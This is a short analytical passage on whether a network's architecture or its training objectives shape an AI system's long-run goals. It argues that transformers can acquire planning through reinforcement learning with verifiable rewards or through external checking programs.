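If architecture includes learning from reward, saying that it decides long-run behaviour is nearly the same as saying that objectives do. The two claims conflict only if architecture means the network's design alone, such as the choice between attention and recurrence. The evidence that different designs converge on similar representations suggests that this choice matters less than training, but that evidence is about representations rather than goals.

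Even in the narrow sense, the design doesn't settle whether a system plans. Nobody builds a planning procedure into a transformer's layers, but a model can write out several approaches, compare them and drop the ones that fail. Byrnes describes RLVR as rewarding this behaviour when it leads to a right answer. Developers can also run thousands of copies of a model and use a program to check their work, as OpenAI did in mathematics. A transformer that starts as an imitator can therefore acquire search from its training or the software around it, without any change to the design of its layers.
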